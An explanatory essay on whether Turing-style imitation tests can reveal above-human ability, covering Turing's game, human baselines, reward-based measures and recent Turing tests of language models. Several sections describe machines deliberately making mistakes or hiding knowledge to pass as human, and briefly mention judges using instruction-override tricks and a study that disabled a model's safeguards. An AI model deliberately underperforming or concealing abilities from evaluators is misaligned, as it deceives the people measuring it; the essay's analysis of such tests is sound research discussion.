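# Can tests based on imitating humans reveal abilities beyond human level?

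## What is an imitation test, and what does "above human level" mean?

A system passes an imitation test if a judge cannot tell its behavior from that of a chosen target, usually a human. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1950 as a way to discuss whether machines can think. For decades no program came close to passing it, but researchers now report that judges fail to tell some language models from people. In some domains, such as chess, machines have long outperformed the best people. This raises the question, which Turing did not set out to answer, of whether a test of resemblance to people can reveal abilities that people lack.

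### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to settling it by opinion poll, which he considered absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

He first described the game without a machine. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, here called the judge, who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is the man and which is the woman. The judge can question either of them, and the answers come back typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that the judge can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. The woman tries to help the judge, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though the man can also claim to be the truthful one.

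A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing's replacement question is whether the judge is wrong as often as before. He therefore originally compared the judge's error rate with the rate in a game between two people, not with the rate expected from guessing. Later in the paper, he restated the game with a man taking the woman's part. This is the now familiar version, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and decides which is which. Turing restricted the game to text because he wanted to separate intellectual from physical capacities and saw no reason to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest.

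Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questions. In today's terms, that is a win rate of at least 30%, meaning that the judge picks the machine as the human in at least 30% of games. This prediction sets a weaker standard than the one in his own question.

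The test also has a two-party form, in which the judge talks to a single hidden party and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing mentions it in passing as the game with one player left out, and compares it to an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. With two hidden parties, exactly one is human, so the judge can compare them, and guessing is right 50% of the time. With only one, a judge who calls everybody human gives every machine a perfect score. A machine's score therefore means little without the score for real people. Passing as human in 60% of conversations is a good result if people manage 65%, and a bad one if they manage 95%. Such details are still disputed. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that none of the studies claiming a pass for language models follow Turing's instructions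 precisely.

A model is indistinguishable from a human if judges do no better than guessing, within a stated margin. A win rate near 50% is not enough to establish this. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study of a Turing test in Finland, shows why the margin is needed. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by all games gives 0.03, compared with 0 for guessing. The study found no significant difference from guessing (p = .865), and the model met the preregistered pass criterion. But 36 games are too few for a precise estimate. Based on the spread the study reports, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right two times in three. Establishing that the win rate is within five percentage points of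 50% would take nearly 400 games.

### What "human level" can mean

Being hard to tell from a person is different from being as good as a person. Chess programs can beat the strongest players, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) aims for a program that plays as people play, and judges it by how closely it matches human moves rather than by an absolute standard of performance. Two equally strong players may still choose different moves in important positions. For ordinary question-answering, *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) compared the answer keys of nine common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with the answers people actually gave, and found 69.7% agreement on average. A program that answered exactly as those participants did would score about 70% on these tests, so a program that scored 100% would have to answer differently from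 them.

A claim that a system is "as good as a person" has to specify which person. The people a system is compared with are its reference group, which can vary even within a single document. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, listed milestones with different reference groups. For folding laundry, the reference group was the median employee of a clothing store. For a quick start at Atari video games it was a novice, for Angry Birds the best human players, and for factual questions an expert on the topic with internet access.

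Whether a robot folds shirts above human level depends on which human performance it is compared with. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an average adult folds a shirt neatly in 25 seconds, a trained shop employee takes 10, the fastest performance on record is 4, and two practised people with a folding board and time to lay out their table fold one every 3 seconds. A robot that takes 15 seconds is above human level if that means the average person, but below it if that means a trained expert, the best performance on record, or a team with time and tools. A robot that takes 8 seconds is faster than the expert but slower than the record and the team.

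Real evaluations use all of these bars, and each brings its own trouble.

Average human performance depends on which people are tested. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking progress toward artificial general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of those adults that a system outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties, such as memory and reasoning. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that most human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, often graduate students or online workers. They want the reference group to be the whole world population. They set an item's level at −log *p* to some base, where *p* is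 the fraction of humanity that can answer it. With base 10, an item that one person in ten gets right is at level 1, and an item that one in a thousand gets right is at level 3. On such a scale, a model can exceed typical people and remain below the most able ones.

The scale has two weaknesses. First, nobody has tested the whole world population, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate from the samples they have, and any errors in its estimates carry over to the levels. Second, the scale cannot rank two tasks that nobody can do, because it is based on human success rates. With about eight billion people alive, the highest level at which anyone succeeds is just under 10, and the formula gives no finite value for an item that nobody can answer.

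The term "expert" is vague. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemical and biological tasks, requires developers who include a human baseline to report at least the number of participants and their qualifications, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell what kind of expert the model has matched. The best performance on record is a clearer standard but an unstable one, since one more participant might have beaten it. Burnell and colleagues consider using the top score in their sample as the threshold a system must match, and note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

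Giving people more time and better tools also raises the human bar. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan experiments, has one of the more demanding human baselines in current use. It recruited 24 people with research experience related to the tasks and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test, and the best human attempt became the bar. That bar is higher than an average expert's performance, but the best of a few attempts is still some way short of a record, and the experts did not work as a team. At the highest end of the range, the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems that outperform the collective expertise of humanity.

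Tools can also complicate the comparison. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764, and the hidden player replies after about 30 seconds with 105621, which is 100 too low. Anyone with a pocket calculator can get the right answer faster, so whether a person outperforms that player may depend on whether they have one. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and systems the same instructions, answer format and access to external tools. They also want to test each system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Older claims often relied on less careful comparisons. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the best systems outscored people on 6 of 8 popular language benchmarks, but that the people and the machines had often worked from different information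 and even on different test items. A claim that a system is "above human level" therefore means little unless it specifies the people, the task and the conditions under which they worked.

### Tests scored by reward

Another family of tests does not use a hidden human. Its framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) made this framework the basis of a general measure of intelligence. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. The environment is the task the agent faces. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number for how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can.

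The method suits animals and programs without language because nobody has to explain the task in words. A dog, for example, learns a trick from the treats. The drawback, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge, is that a low score may mean only that the agent never worked out what the task was.

Their example is a guessing game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, none, one or two, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins one head comes up half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, and no player can expect more. Now weight the coins so that each lands heads 80% of the time. Two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. The player who keeps guessing "one" earns 32 cents a round,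 while a player who has kept count and switched to "two" earns 64. (The switch pays once the chance of heads on each coin passes two thirds.)

That score is calculated without comparing the player to humans. A person may play, and her earnings go on the same scale as everyone else's. Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of score for machines. An IQ score ranks someone relative to a group, and they thought that would suit machines poorly, since some machines might outperform others many times over and every technical advance would shift the group. Their own measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments.

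### Three properties of a test

Whether either family of tests can show ability above human level depends on three properties. Two of them resemble requirements that Legg and Hutter (2007) list in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of the field. To state these properties, we need a definition of "more able" that does not depend on the test. A cautious definition is enough: one system is more able than another if it can do everything the other can and something more.

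The score should keep rising as ability passes human level. A test's ceiling is the level of ability past which the score stops rising. Scoring by reward does not automatically remove a ceiling. With the fair coins, no agent can expect more than 50 cents a round, and a child who notices the pattern will earn that much.

More ability should never lower a test score. It does not in an arithmetic exam, but it can in an imitation test, where Turing expected a machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose to pass as human.

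The score should also rank two systems. A pass-or-fail result cannot rank two systems that both pass, but a win rate can if the difference is larger than the margin of error. A profile over ten faculties can rank them only when one system is at least as good as the other on every faculty. If one is better at memory and the other at reasoning, someone has to decide how much each faculty counts, and a different decision may reverse the ranking. Even a score that ranks every pair of systems can place the more capable one lower if extra ability lowers the score.

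## Why can passing as human not show ability beyond human level?

The best a system can do on an imitation test is answer exactly as people do. Suppose two systems manage this. System A can do only what people can do, while system B can also prove theorems that no mathematician has been able to prove. B is more able in the sense defined above, but an imitation test cannot rank it above A.

People give different replies to the same question, and one person may answer differently on different days. An imitator therefore has to match a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible reply. The same applies to the whole transcript of a game, which records the questions, the replies and the pause before each reply. If A and B both reproduce the human distribution, every transcript is exactly as likely to come from A as from B. Any rule for scoring transcripts, whether one judge's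 verdict, a mark out of ten or the average opinion of a thousand experts, therefore gives A and B the same distribution of scores. One may beat the other in a batch of games, but only by luck. This is true however much more able B is than A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that judges could give probabilities instead of verdicts, such as a 75% chance that one party is the machine. This would help to compare machines that judges can still tell from people. It would not help to compare A and B, because a well-informed judge would have to say 50% every time for both.

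Turing described a similar case to show that one digital computer can do the work of many different machines. His simplest machine is a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn each second unless a lever stops it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. Its three states amount to a storage capacity of about 1.6 binary digits, while the computer then running at Manchester had about 165,000. With the right program, that computer could pass for the wheel to a judge who worked the lever and watched the lamp. The judge could not tell whether the computer had 165,000 digits of storage or 165 million. Turing notes that the imitating computer needs enough storage and speed for the job, so a successful imitation sets a lower limit on the computer's capacity but no upper limit.

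### How often can a judge be right?

The argument extends to imperfect imitators. Take a game with one hidden party, and let a coin toss decide whether it is a human or the machine. Write *P*(*t*) for the probability that a human game produces transcript *t*, and *Q*(*t*) for the probability that a game with the machine does. The best possible judge knows both distributions and names whichever party was more likely to produce the transcript at hand. That judge is right with probability

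½ Σ max(*P*(*t*), *Q*(*t*)) = 1/2 + TV/2, where TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*t*) − *Q*(*t*)|

and both sums run over all possible transcripts. (The step in the middle uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them.) TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no transcript could come from both. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If 20% of human games contain a spelling mistake and only 5% of the machine's games do, TV is at least 0.15, and the best judge is right at least 57.5% of the time.

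With two hidden parties, the judge can compare transcripts and may do better than this, but can still only guess when the distributions are the same. The figures below hold for both versions of the game.

The formula contains no term for ability. It measures how far the machine's replies are from human replies, and a machine can differ from people by being better or worse. Suppose, for example, that people get a certain kind of hard multiplication right 30% of the time, each attempt independent of the last, and the judge asks one such question.

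One machine always answers correctly, while the human does so 30% of the time. The best judge guesses that a right answer came from the machine and a wrong one from the human. This identifies the machine every time and the human 70% of the time, so if the judge is equally likely to face either, the guess is right with probability 0.85. After two questions, the judge mistakes the human for the machine only if the human gets both right, which happens 9% of the time, so the probability of a right guess rises to 0.955.

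Another machine always gets the question wrong. The judge now treats a right answer as the sign of a human, and judges correctly with probability 0.65. With two questions, the judge is misled only when a human gets both wrong, which happens 49% of the time, so the probability of judging correctly rises to 0.755.

With two hidden parties and one question, a machine that always multiplies correctly therefore wins 15% of the time, while one that is always wrong wins 35% of the time, so more ability can lower the score. If a machine is right with probability *q*, the best judge is right with probability 1/2 + |*q* − 0.3|/2 after one question, so the machine wins most often when it is right exactly 30% of the time, as people are. A machine that is right 60% of the time, twice as often as people, wins 35% of the time, the same as the machine that is always wrong.

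Real judges know neither distribution. A judge who believes that machines are bad at arithmetic may assume a correct answer came from a human. The perfect multiplier would then do better than these figures, but its score would reflect the judge's beliefs about machines.

### Mistakes on purpose

A machine that can multiply perfectly can easily hide that ability. If it answers seven multiplication questions in ten wrongly, with the same wrong answers people give, the judge can't use multiplication to tell it from a person.

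Turing recommended that a machine programmed for the game deliberately make arithmetic errors likely to confuse the judge. He was answering the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, which he took to mean that a judge could set some arithmetic and recognise the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He added that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of error, so the machine has to match the kinds of mistakes people make as well as how often they make them.

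The wrong total in Turing's sample addition, described earlier, fits this advice, since a person who forgot to carry from the tens column to the hundreds would get the same total. But the error may not have been intentional. Turing doesn't mention it or say whether the hidden player is the machine, and he explains the use of deliberate mistakes only fourteen pages later. If the error was intentional, the long pause before the answer is also part of the machine's imitation of a person.

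The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment that Turing proposed in 1948, in which a judge plays chess against a program and against a human. Turing thought the judge might find it quite difficult to tell which was which. A program that can beat every human player would have to play below its strength to pass as human.

### What did Turing claim for the game?

Turing saw that the imitation game was unfair to machines. He wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would do very poorly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. He also asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection a very strong one, but answered that if someone nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection."

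That answer works only if Turing meant that passing the test is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so that something that fails might still think. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reads him this way, and adds that the game therefore cannot be a definition of thinking. Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that he did not want to give one.

A system above human level might fail the imitation game because it answers in its own way, so failing is not evidence against it. This protects the test from the complaint that it is unfair to unusual minds, but it also limits what the test can show about such a system. If the system imitates people and passes, its result is the same as that of a system only as able as a person. Turing asked whether machines can think, and he did not claim that the game could also measure how well they think.

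### A test of intelligence or of humanness?

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepts that anything that passed would be intelligent, but objects that only human intelligence could pass. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flying is, so they follow a real seagull on one radar screen and a candidate on another, and say the candidate flies only if they can never tell it from the gull. Their test rightly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses. The philosophers reply, much as Turing did, that failing proves nothing. That is true, but it means they cannot use the test to establish whether a jet flies.

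French then argues that even easy questions can expose a machine. He calls a question subcognitive if the answer reveals the unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". A judge could time a group of volunteers on such pairs the day before the test and then time both hidden parties. The judge could also ask them to rate made-up words. "Flugly" sounds plausible as a child's name for a teddy bear but implausible as the surname of a glamorous film star, because it brings to mind "snugly" and "cuddly". No dictionary contains the word, and French thinks a machine would need something like a human life to rate it as people do.

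He thinks banning such questions would not help, because a plain request to rate pens as weapons or jackets as blankets draws on the same associations. Even a being that differed from us only in having eyes on its knees would reveal that it was not human, because it would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors differently.

Subcognitive questions raise TV in the formula without measuring ability. If system B lacked human associations, a judge could use these questions to catch it as easily as they could catch a weak chatbot.

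French's scoring rule has a flaw, though it doesn't affect this point. His judge picks as human the party whose ratings are closest to the average of the people polled. Individual people's ratings differ from the average, so a program that always gave the average rating would score better than almost any real person. A better judge would compare whole distributions of ratings.

The main reply to French concerned whether a machine could answer his questions. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, argued that a program without a body could answer them using statistics on how often words occur together in a very large collection of text. *Why Co-Occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions* countered that Turney's program, which drew on 350 million web pages, failed even on simple questions because it could not take account of context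 or of relations between words. Language models now learn from far more text, and experiments would have to settle whether judges can still catch them. If Turney was right in principle, a machine could give humanlike ratings without having lived anything like a human life. A pass would then show even less about what lies behind the replies than French believed, and it would still not reveal abilities that people lack.

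In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford made a broader attack than French had five years earlier. They object that the test counts the failure to find a difference as a success. Psychology students learn early not to design such experiments, since finding no difference may mean that there is none or that nobody looked hard enough. A judge who is right half the time may be facing a perfect imitation, or may be asking poor questions. Judges' standards also change. When the early chatbot Eliza appeared, some people found its conversation quite human, but judges at the later Loebner competition, a contest to pick out conversation programs, could identify a program at the first hint of Eliza's style.

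They also say that the game can test only for complete success, because a man who failed to seem feminine in 10% of what he said would almost always lose. They are right that he would almost always lose. If one reply in ten is a slip that no woman would make, 20 replies contain at least one slip 88% of the time, and the best judge is right 94% of the time. But the game can still measure partial success, because shorter games and weaker judges produce a range of win rates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also notes that the machine's task becomes easier or harder with the age and linguistic ability of the human player. These adjustments can separate machines that fall short of people to different degrees, but they cannot separate A from B.

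Hayes and Ford also argue that the test has no room for intelligence that is weaker than, stronger than or different from human intelligence. To pass, they write, a machine must hide any "inhuman talents", which they compare to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed.

Some judges in the contest also rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, well-composed and informative paragraphs. In their survey of tests, Legg and Hutter mention what may be the same incident, in which one judge explained that no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. This shows that knowing more than judges expect can lower even a real person's score, though one or two anecdotes from a contest that restricted the topics of conversation can't show how common such verdicts are.

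Hayes and Ford themselves complicate the comparison with flight. They note that aeroplanes fly at three times the speed of sound, but doubt that one will ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. On the cautious definition of "more able", neither the bird nor the aeroplane is more able than the other. Many real systems are likewise better than people at some things and worse at others, and an imitation test records both as differences from people.

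### A demanding floor

The best defence of the test is that it can expose ability below human level, even though it cannot show ability above it. In Turing's version, the judge may raise almost any subject and follow up any answer, so a machine that lacks something people can do in text always risks being caught. The same property that penalises superior arithmetic also makes inferior arithmetic hard to hide for long. In the multiplication example, the machine that is always wrong still gets past the best judge in about a third of games after one question, but after ten questions the judge is right with probability 0.986.

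How much a pass shows depends on the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that success in many long games, against skilled judges and a variety of skilled human players, is far stronger evidence of intelligence than success in one short game against beginners. If the judge and human player are both working mathematicians, the machine has to hold its own in a conversation between mathematicians, so passing requires more ability, but a pass still can't show ability beyond the human player's level.

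The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass as human without being intelligent. He imagined one that looks up every reply in a huge table of prepared conversations. The objection has logical force, though Legg and Hutter remark that it applies to nearly every test that looks only at behavior. It matters little in practice, because the table would be impossibly large. A conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold, according to a calculation reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But ruling out the table does not rule out every other way of faking intelligence, according to the encyclopedia. A short game with an inexperienced judge leaves much more room for tricks than a long game with an expert.

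### Is imitation harder than being intelligent?

Passing as human might still seem to show ability beyond human level if imitating a human is harder than being as intelligent as one. A machine that passed would then need more ability than human-level intelligence requires.

There is some support for the premise. A machine that is not human needs to know which answer is right, which wrong answers people give, how often, and after how long a pause. Hayes and Ford add that it has to watch the impression it makes throughout the game and be ready to defend itself against suspicion. A later paper by French, *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), goes further and maintains that only a physical, social and behavioral copy of a human could pass. And Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, who replace the people in the test with abstract computers, consider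 being a good imitator more demanding than being a good predictor of a passive sequence. (Predicting what a person will say next is in turn a stricter task than producing something a person might have said.)

But Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write in the same paper that the difficulty of imitating something is not proportional to its intelligence, and seems to depend instead on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it. Suppose one target answers a million yes-or-no questions from a list that somebody filled in by tossing a coin, and another plays noughts and crosses without ever losing. The list is not intelligent, but an exact imitation of it almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits, while a short program can play perfect noughts and crosses. The list is hard to imitate because it contains so many arbitrary details. Human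 beings have many such details too, including typing errors, half-remembered facts and feelings about the word "Flugly".

Passing as human cannot require more ability than a human has, because the hidden human in the test meets the standard without any special effort. The more a system differs from humans, the harder it is for that system to imitate them. A six-year-old from Glasgow passes for a native every day, but a visitor from abroad may find that harder than learning calculus.

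Suppose one machine does have a surplus. It computes the correct product, then uses a detailed model of human error to give a wrong answer that a person might give. A second machine never computes the product and draws its answer from a record of what people have said. Their transcripts have the same distribution, so the argument about A and B applies again. To learn that one of them had computed the correct product, an investigator would have to look inside the machines or give them a task that didn't require imitating a person. A language model's win rate can change with a prompt that tells it what sort of person to imitate, even though the prompt doesn't change the underlying model.

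A judge could ask system B to prove a theorem that no one has proved. If B supplied a proof and a proof-checking program confirmed it, the judge would have excellent evidence of ability beyond human level. But the judge would also know that B was the machine, so B would lose the game. To count the proof in B's favor, someone would have to score the proof itself instead of B's resemblance to a human.

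## What have Turing tests of language models measured?

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested language models with two groups of ordinary judges: 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire study participants.

Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden human. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. After up to five minutes, the judge chose one of them as the human and explained the choice. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, in which a typical conversation had eight messages.

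Three of the machines were language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The fourth was Eliza, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that the judges could spot a simple machine. If they couldn't, their failure to spot a language model would have meant little.

Every language model received a short prompt saying that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also contained the game's instructions and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama received a longer prompt that added a persona: a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand, and this persona did best. They report these win rates:

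| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Eliza | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both groups mistook Eliza, a program from the 1960s, for the human in nearly a quarter of games. That is well below the half expected from guessing, so they could identify a weak machine.

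Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By that rule, GPT-4.5 and Llama both passed with the persona. The evidence for Llama is weaker than its overall win rate of 56% suggests, because its win rate differed between the two groups of judges. Llama with the persona won 45% of its games against the students, but they judged only 108 such games, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 55%. The students may have been guessing, or they may have been able to identify Llama nearly two times in three.

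Five minutes is also a short time to question two strangers, so Jones and Bergen added an experiment with 205 new online participants and 396 games. Each game had to run for the full 15 minutes, and a typical conversation now had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 alongside Llama. They conclude that three current systems, with suitable prompts, have reached a win rate of at least 50%. The third must be GPT-5, since GPT-4o and Eliza fell far short.

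### The effect of the persona

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, so a low win rate may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt yet. GPT-4o, for example, won 21% of its games here without a persona, but in an earlier two-party study judges took it for a human 77% of the time when it had one. (The two-party format probably helped too.)

Without the persona, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than Eliza. Eliza mostly turns the judge's words into questions and cannot add two numbers, while GPT-4.5 can write working computer programs. A test that can't distinguish them is a poor measure even of abilities well below human level.

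The experiment does not show which part of the persona mattered, because the longer prompt changed the character's age, temperament and vocabulary all at once. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Bergen attributes the models' wins to making the kinds of mistakes a human would make rather than to displaying knowledge.

### What judges asked and what helped them

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, such as asking about the other party's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Most of these conversations therefore didn't cover the subjects on which a very able machine would stand out.

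The judges most often explained their verdicts by citing style (27% of reasons), such as a typing error or wording that seemed human, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that one party felt right.

Judges were most often correct in games where they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore them. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy to imitate.

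Judges who treated ignorance as a sign of being human were right more often than judges who gave most other reasons. One judge decided a party was human because "they didn't know something that any AI should know." Another did so because the party had made an error.

Turing expected that a machine would have to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass as human. Language models now have to hide almost anything a person might not know. For example, a model that can name the capital of every country and translate a sentence into forty languages must avoid doing whichever of these its character couldn't. The persona of an introverted young person may help because it makes short answers and gaps in knowledge plausible.

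Passing a Turing test does not show that a model hid anything, though, because a model that says it has never heard of a treaty may be telling the truth.

### Why a win rate above 50% does not mean more than human

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73% of its games. PsyPost's headline, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, accurately describes these judgments. But a machine can't actually be more human than a person, and the result doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the people it played against.

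A machine cannot win more than half its games against the best possible judge, because that judge can always guess at random. If a machine wins more than 50% of its games, by more than luck would explain, its judges must be wrong about what people are like.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a machine uses slang in 95% of its conversations and people use it in 50% of theirs. The judge takes slang as a sign of a human, so if only one party uses it, the judge picks that party. Otherwise the judge guesses at random. The machine is the only one using slang in 47.5% of games, and it wins all of them. In another 50% of games, both parties or neither use slang, and the machine wins half of those. Its win rate is therefore 72.5%, almost the same as GPT-4.5's.

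A judge who learned the true figures would pick the party that did not use slang, and would be right 72.5% of the time. The machine's win rate would drop from 72.5% to 27.5%, although the machine had not changed.

If the conversations of GPT-4.5 with the persona had followed the same distribution as human ones, judges would have been right half the time on average, whatever they believed. They were wrong 73% of the time, far more than luck can explain, so the model's conversations must have differed from human ones in ways that these judges associated with people. GPT-4.5 with the persona was therefore not indistinguishable from a human, if that means that judges do no better or worse than guessing.

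Jones and Bergen describe a win rate above 50% as outperforming the human participants and as a much stronger test of a model's ability. That is fair if the ability is getting a stranger to pick you as the human, but even then the participants set a modest standard. The hidden humans were students and online recruits who each played that role in four rounds, while the model used a persona that had already outperformed the alternatives in trials.

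Above 50%, a machine's win rate rises when the machine better matches the judges' mistaken beliefs, and falls when the judges correct those beliefs. Win rates between 50% and 100% therefore don't measure ability beyond human level.

### Was there nothing to notice, or did judges miss it?

Hayes and Ford objected that judges who find no difference may not have looked hard enough. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond pass or fail* that the usual Turing test cannot show whether they did. Rathi, Bergen and Jones likewise describe the test as an evaluation of the judge. They gave transcripts of finished games to new people, who did about as well as the judges who had asked the questions.

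One way to find out is to give the same replies to a different kind of judge. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Their 2025 preprint was titled *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

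In the three language tasks, people and machines wrote a caption for an image, gave a word associated with another word, or held a conversation. In the three vision tasks, they named the main color of an image, listed three things visible in it, or produced a sequence of eye movements across it. In most of the tests, a judge saw one finished answer or conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine.

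Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into two groups. Their input was either embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words, sentences or images) or the coordinates of the eye movements. Each figure below is the average of the share of human answers and the share of machine answers that judges identified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

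| Task | Human judges | Trained AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 53% | better than people |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Main color | 58% | worse than people |
| Objects in an image | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

People's accuracy was close to chance on every task, although a simple program could find differences in the answers. The program that judged captions did not receive the images, and the one that judged conversations received only single sentences, while people read the whole exchange.

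Most people have never had to read another person's eye movements from a diagram, so almost any reasonable program could pass the eye-movement task. As a check, Zhang and colleagues placed the same eye movements on unrelated images. Judges were right only half the time, so their difficulty had little to do with how well the programs imitated people.

The comparison between human and AI judges was also uneven, because the classifiers had learned from thousands of labelled answers and most of the people had seen none. Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only a few dozen examples, as many as people saw in a short practice session with feedback. People then did better than the classifiers on captions and colors, the two were about equal on conversation, and the classifiers stayed ahead on word association, objects and eye movements. The classifiers' advantage on captions had therefore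 come largely from their extra training. The practice session made no significant difference to how well people did.

The chatbot Blenderbot's results depended heavily on the judge. It was the best imitator according to human judges, who labelled conversations between machines as human 67% of the time when it took part, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. But the trained classifier detected it more easily than any other language model in the conversation task.

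Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test on a mobile app, closer to Turing's game, in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo and always reached the correct verdict. The researchers suggest several reasons, including refusals in which the model said it was an AI and its ease with technical terms from physics and chemistry that most people would struggle with. Superior knowledge may therefore have given the model away again. When they repeated the test with Llama-3-70B and disabled its safeguards, the 28 judges made some mistakes, though they were more accurate in longer conversations.

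These systems are old by current standards, and newer ones may imitate people better, but the study's finding about ability does not depend on their age. A model's success at imitation was barely related to its score on standard accuracy measures. Of two captioning models, GIT scored higher on these measures, but BLIP was better at passing as human. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with an image of a dog that is mostly hidden. If people mistake the dog for a wolf, a model that also labels it a wolf is wrong but imitates them well.

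### How much do the replies give away?

Zhao and colleagues measured how much information a reply contains about its author, and how much of that information judges use. They used only full-mark answers to the *Strange Stories* test, which consists of short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each followed by a question about what a character thinks or means. Each judge read a story with one human answer and one machine answer, and tried to pick either the human's or the machine's. The 3,824 participants made one choice each.

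Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human answers from machine answers using 12 features of the text, such as length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. It identified the author correctly 98.3% of the time when the machine was GPT-4 and 92.5% when it was GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones, but the classifier could still easily tell them apart.

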